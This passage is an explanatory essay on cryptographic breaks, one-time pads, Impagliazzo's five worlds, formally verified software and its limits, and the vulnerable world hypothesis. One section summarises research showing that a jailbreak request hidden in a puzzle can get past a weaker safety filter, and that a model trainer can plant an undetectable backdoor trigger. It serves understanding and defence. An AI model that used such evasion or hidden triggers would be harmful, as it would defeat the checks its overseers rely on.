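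The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only methods that already lacked the agency's approval for these networks. As Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance does not say that any of them has been broken. But Valsorda's conclusion has some other support. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often call a system broken if an attack on it needs less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry out that attack.

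If Valsorda is right, the discovery must exploit something special about these curves. The best published attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that no method can do much better if it only adds points on the curve and ignores how a computer represents them. Like the lower bound for sorting by comparisons, this one doesn't cover methods that use more information.

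There is less agreement about RSA. SMBlog takes the NSA's continued acceptance of it as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, or perhaps have proved that factoring is hard. A proof is much less likely, because it would also settle P versus NP. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people after a briefing to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. His advice may have been only a precaution, since a quantum computer would break both.

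The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". The mathematical facts were true before anyone knew them, but they gave nobody any power until someone discovered them. If spies had found them earlier, they would have had that power in secret, as GCHQ had public-key encryption in the 1970s. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew.

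Some officials want to control the search for further weaknesses. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and limit what commercial AI users can do. According to Soghoian's account of a Reuters report from December 6, the NSA had already shut down the companies' research on breaking encryption. The companies had argued a day earlier that other countries' laboratories could make similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives this argument some support, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

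### The one-time pad

One old method of encryption, the one-time pad, is safe from every future discovery. The pad is a list of random symbols, as long as the message, that the sender and recipient share in advance and use only once. Suppose the message is the PIN 4827 and the pad is 6359. The sender adds each pair of digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 0176. The recipient subtracts the pad the same way to get 4827 back.

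An eavesdropper who sees 0176 learns nothing except the length of the message. If the pad had been 9065, the message would have been 1111, and each of the 10,000 possible PINs has exactly one pad that gives 0176. All the pads are equally likely, so even someone with unlimited computing power could only guess. Shannon proved in the 1940s that this method provides perfect secrecy.

He also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. With only 1,000 possible keys, for example, an eavesdropper who saw the encrypted PIN 0176 could narrow the 10,000 possible PINs to at most 1,000. Reusing a pad is also dangerous, because subtracting one encrypted message from the other removes the pad. The Soviet Union reused some of its pads in the 1940s, which helped American code breakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

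An attacker can also change a message without being able to read it. Adding 1 to the last digit of 0176 turns the PIN into 4828. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a way to detect such changes that also relies on no unproved assumption. It uses some extra secret digits, and users can make the chance of error as small as they like.

Storage is now cheap enough to make long pads practical. Two people who exchanged 100,000 characters a day could use a one-terabyte disk of random data for about 27,000 years. But one person must first get the disk to the other, and an online shop cannot hand one to every new customer, so the internet needs public-key encryption. Quantum devices can send pads over long distances with security that depends on physics instead of hard mathematical problems, but this requires special equipment and some other way to confirm who is at each end.

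So no mathematical discovery could end all secret communication, but one could end secret communication between strangers, which has been possible only since the 1970s.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are truly hard, and nobody knows which one we live in.

| World | Which problems are hard | Encryption that is possible |
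|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something almost as strong is true | One-time pads |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but their hard cases are too difficult to find | One-time pads |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | One-time pads |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Ciphers with short shared keys, and digital signatures |
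| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | All of these and public-key encryption |

Impagliazzo explained the differences with a story about a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve. In Heuristica, finding such a problem would take the teacher about as long as Gauss would need to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher could easily find one, but would not know the answer either. In Minicrypt, the teacher could pose such a problem and then reveal the answer. In Cryptomania, the teacher could even share the answer with another pupil by speaking aloud in front of Gauss, who still could not work it out.

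Pessiland is the worst of the five worlds for most purposes, because many useful problems are too hard to solve, yet that difficulty cannot be used for encryption. A proof that P and NP are different would not make the internet safe, because we could still be living in Heuristica or Pessiland.

The worlds describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, which may be quite different from what happens in practice. Today's ciphers could stay safe forever even if we live in Algorithmica, provided the fast algorithms are all galactic. Living in Cryptomania, meanwhile, wouldn't guarantee that a particular system at a particular key length survives tomorrow.

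Levin found a function that must be one-way if any function is. It runs all short programs within a time limit, so if a one-way function exists, one of those programs computes it. If one-way functions exist, as they do in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, then we already have one that no discovery will make easy to reverse on large enough inputs. But like Levin's search algorithm, it is far too inefficient to use.

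### Replacing broken systems

When an encryption system is broken, people usually switch to another. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) calls the December news a big deal but not the end of the world, because better algorithms are already available. Switching is much easier if engineers have planned for it. CIRG recommends designing software so that people can quickly switch encryption methods, and asks NIST to standardize more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

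Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. New algorithms can have flaws that nobody has found yet, as SIKE did before it was broken.

CIRG therefore also recommends hybrids, which combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both. For example, software can send a separate secret with each system and then mix the two secrets to make a key. According to Martin, ML-KEM protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, usually alongside an older method.

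If two encryption systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in the next ten years, the chance of a hybrid of the two failing would be only one in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent, because one new mathematical technique, or one AI system very good at finding attacks, could defeat both. A hybrid of RSA and elliptic curves would be little help against a quantum computer, since Shor's algorithm can break both.

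Replacing an encryption system also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that some secrets will get out if the years they must be kept, plus the years it takes to change systems, exceed the years until the old system fails. If changing systems takes five years and the old one fails in 20, anything that must stay secret for more than 15 years is at risk.

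### A stream of breaks or a final one

Attacks on one system with a fixed key length cannot keep improving forever. If the best attack takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, discoveries can halve the work at most 128 times before only one step remains. A single improvement cut the best attack on the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, leaving at most 38 halvings. Breaks could therefore continue forever only if people kept creating new systems or lengthening the keys of old ones.

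Longer keys have kept RSA in use for almost 50 years. In 1977 its inventors challenged readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number, which Rivest estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after eight months of work, using about 1,600 computers and a much better algorithm. Today's RSA keys usually have at least 617 digits, far too many for the best published methods to factor on ordinary computers.

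Longer keys work because the attacker's task still grows much faster than the user's. They would not protect against a polynomial-time attack. If encryption took *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a key of *n* bits and breaking it took *n*<sup>3</sup>, an attacker facing a 10,000-bit key would need only 10,000 times as many steps as the user. Shor's algorithm would weaken RSA in this way, and users would have to abandon the system rather than lengthen its keys.

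In a series of discoveries that break encryption, each one mostly restores an ability that attackers had before users last changed systems. The series could continue for as long as people keep adopting systems with hidden flaws, even if nobody ever gains a new kind of capability.

A final break would be a practical method that defeats every possible public-key system, or even every cipher with a short key. Such a method could exist only in some of Impagliazzo's worlds. It would do far more damage than the fall of one system, because the only replacement would be keys delivered in advance. But it could happen only once, and after a method that broke every cipher with a short key, code breakers would have no more mathematical discoveries of this kind to make, however much mathematics remained.

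If secure public-key systems exist, the stream of discoveries that break encryption could also end without a disaster. People might eventually adopt a system with no flaw to find, and attacks on it would stop improving. But unless someone proved it secure, nobody could be sure that the next discovery would not break it.

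## Whether software can be certified safe

Many attacks on computers exploit mistakes in programs without breaking the encryption. A proof that a program contains no such mistakes would hold however skilled later attackers became, much as the secrecy of the one-time pad does. Computability theory limits what such proofs can do, but less than people often suppose.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it always gives correct square roots. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

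The same reasoning applies to what a program does to a computer. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever delete a certain file. To find out whether a program *p* halts on an input *x*, we could write a new program, T, with two steps:

1. Run *p* on *x* in a simulation that cannot touch the real file.
2. Delete the real file.

T reaches the second step only if *p* halts, so T deletes the file exactly when *p* halts on *x*. We could therefore find out whether *p* halts on *x* by giving T's text to the checker, without running T. No algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

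Changing the second step extends the result to other properties. If step 2 runs a program that computes square roots correctly, T computes square roots if *p* halts and nothing otherwise. A perfect test of whether a program computes square roots correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

### What the theorem allows

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove properties of particular programs. For example, although rule 30 may be computationally irreducible, its leftmost black cell provably moves one place left at every step.

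A checker can be right about every program it accepts if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. For example, it could reject any program whose text contains a command for deleting files, even if the program would never run it. Every such checker must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions and have a perfect checker, which is impossible.

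Even if a safe program is rejected, we can still preserve what it does. We can run any program inside a guard that blocks attempts to delete a protected file. The guarded program is safe, and if the original was already safe, it behaves as it did before. But a guard works only if it can recognize harm in time to block it, and it has no general way to recognize advice that will turn out badly.

Programmers can also use a restricted language in which every program halts, because every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts and programs have no other way to repeat themselves. Such a language can still express any calculation that finishes within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, because a loop can repeat 2<sup>*n*</sup> times. In any language, we can also check how a program behaves on a given input for a limited time by simulating it for that long.

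Another approach is to have the supplier prove that a program meets the user's requirements. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes proof-carrying code, in which the program comes with such a proof. The user needs to trust only a small program that checks the proof. This checking is mechanical, even if the proof took years to find.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) formally specified what the kernel should do and proved that its code always follows the specification. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, provided the hardware and the other unverified parts work correctly.

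The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years. Of those person-years, 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into general tools. Ordinary use and adapting the kernel to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144, mostly simple mistakes such as typing errors, though many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

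The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. In that time, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it up. They also found mistakes in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

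CompCert is a compiler that has been proved correct. Leroy reports that the compiler and its proof together took 42,000 lines and about three person-years, and that the programs it produced ran only 7 to 12 percent slower than those from a standard compiler with moderate optimization. For one step, which requires solving a graph-coloring problem much like coloring a map, CompCert checks the answer instead of relying on a proof that the method for finding it is correct. An unverified program proposes a coloring, and a small verified one rejects it if any two neighbors have the same color.

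Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested produced some wrong code, but the errors in CompCert, which is partly verified, came from its unverified parts. After its developers fixed those errors, six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code. Testing also improved the ordinary compilers. John Regehr, one of the researchers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert and two unverified compilers and found no errors in any of the three compilers. Random tests can still miss rare errors because they don't cover every input, as a proof does.

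These projects are small. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and that a conventional kernel has about 1,000 times as much code as seL4. If the conventional kernel's specification were also 1,000 times as long, the proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Dividing the kernel into 1,000 independent parts could reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser considers such calculations highly optimistic because the parts of a real system depend on one another.

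### The falling cost of proof

Those estimates are for proofs written by people. In 2026, AI systems wrote much longer proofs in days. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026), agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the computer-checked version has 43.1 million lines. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof. A team led by Georges Gonthier had taken six years to check one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, finishing in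 2012.

The number of lines exaggerates the change, because machine-written proofs can be very long-winded, as Anthropic's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. Mathematics is also easier to specify than software. People had to write only one line of Lean to state Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof worthless.

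Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer, kirancodes, used Claude to attack lean-zip with 105 million test runs. The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found a crash in an unverified part and a serious memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

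### Where proofs can fail

The theorem about lean-zip would also be true of a program that "compressed" files by leaving them unchanged. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything people want, because their wishes are not a formal statement. Heiser makes this point about seL4. Researchers can reduce the risk of omissions by proving further facts about a specification, such as that it does not allow one program to alter another's data without permission.

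Even a verified program can fail on faulty hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows change. Researchers described it in 2014, five years after the original seL4 proof. The proof was still correct, but it assumed that memory keeps its contents. Programs can also leak secrets through how long their operations take. Sison (2026) explains that an operating system can prevent such leaks only with hardware support, and modern processors lack some of the features it needs.

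The program that checks proofs can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel, the small core that checks every proof. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Using a second checker as well would have helped, but according to the release notes for Lean (2026), Kumar also found a bug in one such checker, and a single false proof could exploit both bugs.

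Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different trick. When a program requested a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logic gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The false proof was easy to expose because Lean lists the assumptions behind every theorem, and this theorem's list included an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct. Anthropic's real proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

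Bugs like these are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith. They matter much more if suppliers must submit proofs before anyone will run their software, because a dishonest supplier could search for bugs in the checker instead of making the software safe.

Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs because nobody writes their behavior line by line. In the most common simple type, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of active units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for such networks. Verification programs can often rule out many combinations at once, and researchers have verified useful properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Large language models are harder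 to verify because they have billions of adjustable numbers and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer to check them against.

### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Every certificate relies on the formal system used in its proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955. For any statement P, such a system F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only if F already proves P.

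Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P is true", and let G be F with the negation of P added as an axiom. G proves that P is false, and therefore that F does not prove P. G also proves that if F does not prove P, then adding the negation of P to F causes no contradiction, so G is consistent. Since G proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. This means the negation of P contradicts F, so F proves P.

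Löb's theorem makes it difficult for a program to approve its own replacement. Suppose a program acts only after proving in F that the action is safe, and its proposed replacement is a faster program that follows the same rule. One way to approve the replacement in advance would be to prove in F that any action F proves safe really is safe. By the theorem, F can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe, so the old program would have to work through the new one's decisions itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The old program could instead approve a replacement that uses a weaker system, but a long series of such replacements would need weaker and weaker systems.

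The old program can avoid the obstacle by requiring the new program to submit a proof with every action and checking each proof itself. It then doesn't have to establish first that F is reliable in general. This slows the new program down, but checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it.

People can also prove a system consistent by working in a stronger one. In 2006 John Harrison added an axiom to the proof checker HOL Light and used the extended version to prove that the logic of the ordinary version is consistent. Anyone who doubted the extra axiom would need another reason to trust the result. But a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Users of certified software have to trust some axioms without proof, as mathematicians do when they use ZFC.

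### Undecidability and AI

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard. They conclude that developers should build models from operations already proved to meet the standard, rather than try to prove afterward that an arbitrary model meets it. They also want a guarantee that every model stops after finitely many steps.

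This is a sensible response to Rice's theorem, but combining safe parts does not always give a safe whole. A component that reads private files and another that sends messages could each be harmless alone, yet leak the files when combined. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80 percent of the work went into showing that certain facts about the whole kernel always held. Proving that a program will halt is also a weak guarantee, since it can do a great deal of damage before it stops.

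Undecidability is not the main obstacle to certifying many AI models. A language model that reads at most 1,000 word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,000, and writes an answer of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs. A computer could in principle test them all, but there are about 10<sup>4,700</sup>, and someone would have to define which answers are acceptable. Rice's theorem is more relevant to AI agents that can run for an unlimited time and keep adding to their memory.

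*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes much further, claiming that the halting problem leaves computers "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is wrong, because a computer can predict that a program for adding two numbers will stop. There is also no evidence that people can solve the halting problem, so the problem gives no reason to think they differ from machines in this respect.

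Other impossibility results depend on cryptographic assumptions. In 2025 Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some language models no efficient filter can recognize every harmful request. Because the filter has less computing power than the model it protects, an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. Goldwasser and other colleagues had shown in 2022 that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a trigger that no efficient test can find.

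These results are a more practical warning than Rice's theorem because they concern limited computing power and deliberate deception. But they show only that some models defeat outside inspection, and a buyer could still refuse any model that came without a proof. They also rest on unproved assumptions that would be false if P equaled NP.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would require such proofs. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a guaranteed limit on the chance of harm. The verifier might check each proposed action instead of the whole AI system, which avoids analyzing a huge neural network.

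The hardest part of certifying software as safe is probably modeling the world it acts on. If engineers know a robot arm's strength and reach, a verifier could give quite a strong guarantee that the arm will stay inside its cage. Proving that a new drug will hurt nobody would take an accurate model of the human body, which no one has, so any guarantee would be only as reliable as the biology it was based on.

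### Choosing what to run

A civilization could certify every program it runs by refusing to run any program without a proof of safety. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because nobody has to judge every possible program. The civilization would lose some useful programs because nobody could find proofs for them, although guards would save many. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, such a rule might become only a small burden.

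The certificates would cover only the harms people had thought to specify, and new discoveries can reveal others, as Rowhammer did. People would therefore have to keep revising the requirements and rechecking old programs. Endless discovery could make this work endless too, unless the number of ways to do serious harm is finite.

Many dangerous things, such as viruses and foreign armies, are also not programs that anyone chooses to run, so no one can require proof that they are safe before they arrive. A rule against uncertified software protects people only if everyone capable of causing serious harm obeys it.

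## Whether endless discovery means endless danger

A rule against uncertified software does not protect against a discovery that is dangerous in itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are harmful or mixed, and a black one is an invention that destroys the civilization that makes it, either always or by default. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back, meaning they cannot un-invent something.

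Nuclear weapons were a gray ball, since building a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. No government could have kept this secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have been willing and able to do it.

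Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they greatly strengthen policing and global governance. The death of 15 percent of the world's population would count as devastation. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

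He also writes that if research continues, people will eventually draw any black ball in the urn. This is true if the urn holds finitely many balls. If the urn never empties, people could draw forever without drawing a particular ball, and their chance of survival depends on how the risk changes from one draw to the next.

### Surviving every draw

Suppose the *n*th discovery has a chance *p*(*n*) of ending civilization, each chance is below 1, and the risks are independent. The chance of surviving an endless series of discoveries is the product of the chances of surviving each one. This product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*(1) + *p*(2) + *p*(3) + … is finite.

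| Risk from each discovery | Sum of all the risks | Chance of surviving through discovery 1,000 | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 1/*n*, starting at *n* = 2 | Infinite | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, starting at *n* = 2 | About 0.64 | 50.05% | 50% |
| 10% at first, then half as much each time | 0.2 | 81% | 81% |

In the second case, the chance of surviving through discovery *N* is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N*. Everything cancels except 1/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows. In the third case, similar canceling leaves (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), which never falls below one half.

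A finite sum is enough because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate risks. If the sum is finite, then from some point on the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all of those is more than one half. The chance of surviving the earlier discoveries is also above zero, because there are finitely many of them and none is certain to be fatal. If the sum is infinite, then because 1 − *p* is never more than *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718, the chance of surviving the first *N* discoveries is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of their risks, which falls to zero as the sum grows.

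Discoveries continue forever in all four cases, so their number does not decide the outcome. Catastrophe is avoidable only if the risk falls toward zero fast enough. A risk of 1/*n* falls toward zero too slowly, so catastrophe is still certain.

A short list of dangers can also make survival very unlikely. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilizations that face several independent threats and assumes that every survival rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely for each threat. The average chance of surviving one threat is then one half, and the average chance of surviving ten is 1 in 1,024. That figure comes from the assumption rather than from evidence about any particular threat.

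Past experience cannot show whether the sum of the risks is finite. For example, the risk might halve with each of the first thousand discoveries and then be one in a million for every later one. A civilization would have the same 81 percent chance of getting through the first thousand, but catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

### Linked discoveries and defenses

Real discoveries are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the urn has no black balls, and that otherwise every discovery carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The chance of surviving forever is 50 percent, even though the risk of each discovery, judged before any are made, is always 1 in 2,000. The finite-sum condition still works if *p*(*n*) means the risk to a civilization that has survived all the earlier discoveries. That risk falls because each discovery survived makes it more likely that the urn is safe.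 After 1,000 discoveries, the chance that it is safe is 73 percent.

Bostrom accepts that the simple urn is unrealistic and suggests adding textures that give clues to a ball's color, strings that pull out several balls together, and a crowd of people reaching in. Clues could help people avoid some balls, but in a crowd one person could still draw a ball that everyone else has avoided. Clues can also mislead. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

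One discovery can also make another much safer, which the urn leaves out by treating danger as a fixed property of each ball. Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that fire is easier to deal with where people have fire-resistant materials and firefighters. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open when someone invents a weapon and close when a defense becomes affordable. If a weapon brought a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until the defense arrived, the total risk would be 33 percent if the defense took 20 years and about 10 percent if it took five. The order of discoveries therefore matters even if people eventually make them all. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but some weapons may have no possible defense.

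### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen is particularly concerned with "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easy to carry out, almost impossible to control and destructive enough to end humanity or at least cause a worldwide catastrophe. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet.

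The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry. The example shows why a long history without disaster is poor evidence that no such weakness exists. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the example, and it does not show that Earth has a similar weakness.

Nielsen argues that a simple recipe for ruin could exist even though natural processes haven't produced one in billions of years, because random events try only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. People who understand a subject can search in the right place, as mathematicians do when they find useful theorems among mostly useless truths. So even if recipes for ruin are an extremely small share of possible technologies, people might find one soon.

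The size of the urn also offers some hope. Nielsen thinks people will never discover most possible technologies, so an endless urn could hold infinitely many black balls that nobody ever draws. This is less reassuring about recipes for ruin. Under the technological completion conjecture, someone will eventually obtain the important basic capabilities, and an easy way to destroy a city would presumably be one of them.

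### Dangers that stay after the draw

A discovery can stay dangerous long after it is made, because people may still have the means to use it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a technology that can end civilization and remains in many hands. If 1,000 people could use it and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be about 0.1 percent. Half of such civilizations would end within about 700 years. The model keeps these numbers constant, which the paper calls unlikely in a real civilization, where weapons, defenses and politics change.

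An old technology can increase this kind of risk by getting cheaper, without anyone discovering a new kind of capability. If falling prices let 10,000 people use it instead of 1,000, the 700 years would shrink to about 70.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls the danger of having a technology "state risk" and the danger of developing it "transition risk." The simple urn has only transition risk. With state risk, there is a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A constant yearly risk therefore makes catastrophe eventually certain, and so does one that falls only in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* years.

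If more advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough, moving faster through the dangerous levels reduces state risk. At 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is 9.5 percent if passing through those levels takes a century, but 4.9 percent if it takes 50 years. If technology never becomes safe enough, a temporary speedup makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. This reasoning assumes that protective technologies speed up as much as dangerous ones.

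### Wealth and safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

In their main example, the yearly risk is proportional to *A* × *x*<sup>2</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. If *A* doubles and people still consume all they can, the risk doubles. If they instead hold consumption at its old level, *x* falls to one half and the risk is halved, because 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

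In one simulation, a society chooses the balance of consumption and safety that best fits its preferences. Its yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines, giving it a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. Some of the numbers were chosen to make this pattern easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

The result depends on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can raise welfare. If there is, people in the model eventually give up enough consumption to survive. If there isn't, they keep accepting too much risk, and catastrophe is certain. A limit would therefore help a civilization survive, but new products that kept raising it could undo this benefit.

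The model also assumes that society can act on its preferences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline in risk. Bostrom gives the example of two countries, each with weapons that would let it escape almost unharmed if it struck first. Both might prefer peace and be rich enough to pay for it, yet each would have a reason to attack before the other did.

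### After technology levels off

A civilization could go on proving theorems after its technology had leveled off. If the later theorems led to no new capabilities, they would add no transition risk. Only finitely many risks in the sum would then be nonzero, so the sum would be finite. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *What is existential security*, suggests that such a technological ceiling might stop new risks from appearing.

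But the civilization would first have to survive long enough to reach the ceiling. Even if only 1,000 capabilities were possible, it would not survive obtaining them all if one was certain to be fatal.

A civilization that stopped making discoveries would still face state risk, the risk from technology it already has. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stopping all progress freezes the yearly risk at a level above zero, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Very slow progress has the same result. With the values from their simulation, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the returns to research diminish quickly and larger economies are much more dangerous. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already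 exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero. If all risk came from making new discoveries, however, stopping would be the safest choice.

These results may overstate the danger of a plateau on which people keep getting better at safety. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup> as protective policies and tools improve. If the rest of technology leveled off while that factor kept falling, the total risk would be finite. Endless learning would then protect the civilization if enough of it was about safety.

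People could also leave some discoveries unused. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* argues that a civilization would be quite safe if it knew how to make nuclear weapons but never built them. This restraint works best for weapons that need large factories, and would not work for Szilard's imaginary bomb or a fast way to break a cipher.

Ord argues that people must keep reducing the risk from century to century to reach existential security. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, a civilization would last 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth of its value each century, the risks would add up to only 10 percent, and the chance of surviving forever would be just over 90 percent. Ord compares this to a budget of risk that all generations must share. Some of the work may not need repeating, because institutions that manage risk well can protect later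 centuries too.

A civilization that could not reduce its risk any further might still be safe enough. *What is existential security* points out that the future may be finite, since the stars will eventually die. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

Spreading out could help reach such low levels. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that extinction becomes much less likely if parts of humanity survive or fail independently. If ten settlements each had an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But news of a dangerous discovery could reach every settlement, so their risks would not be independent.

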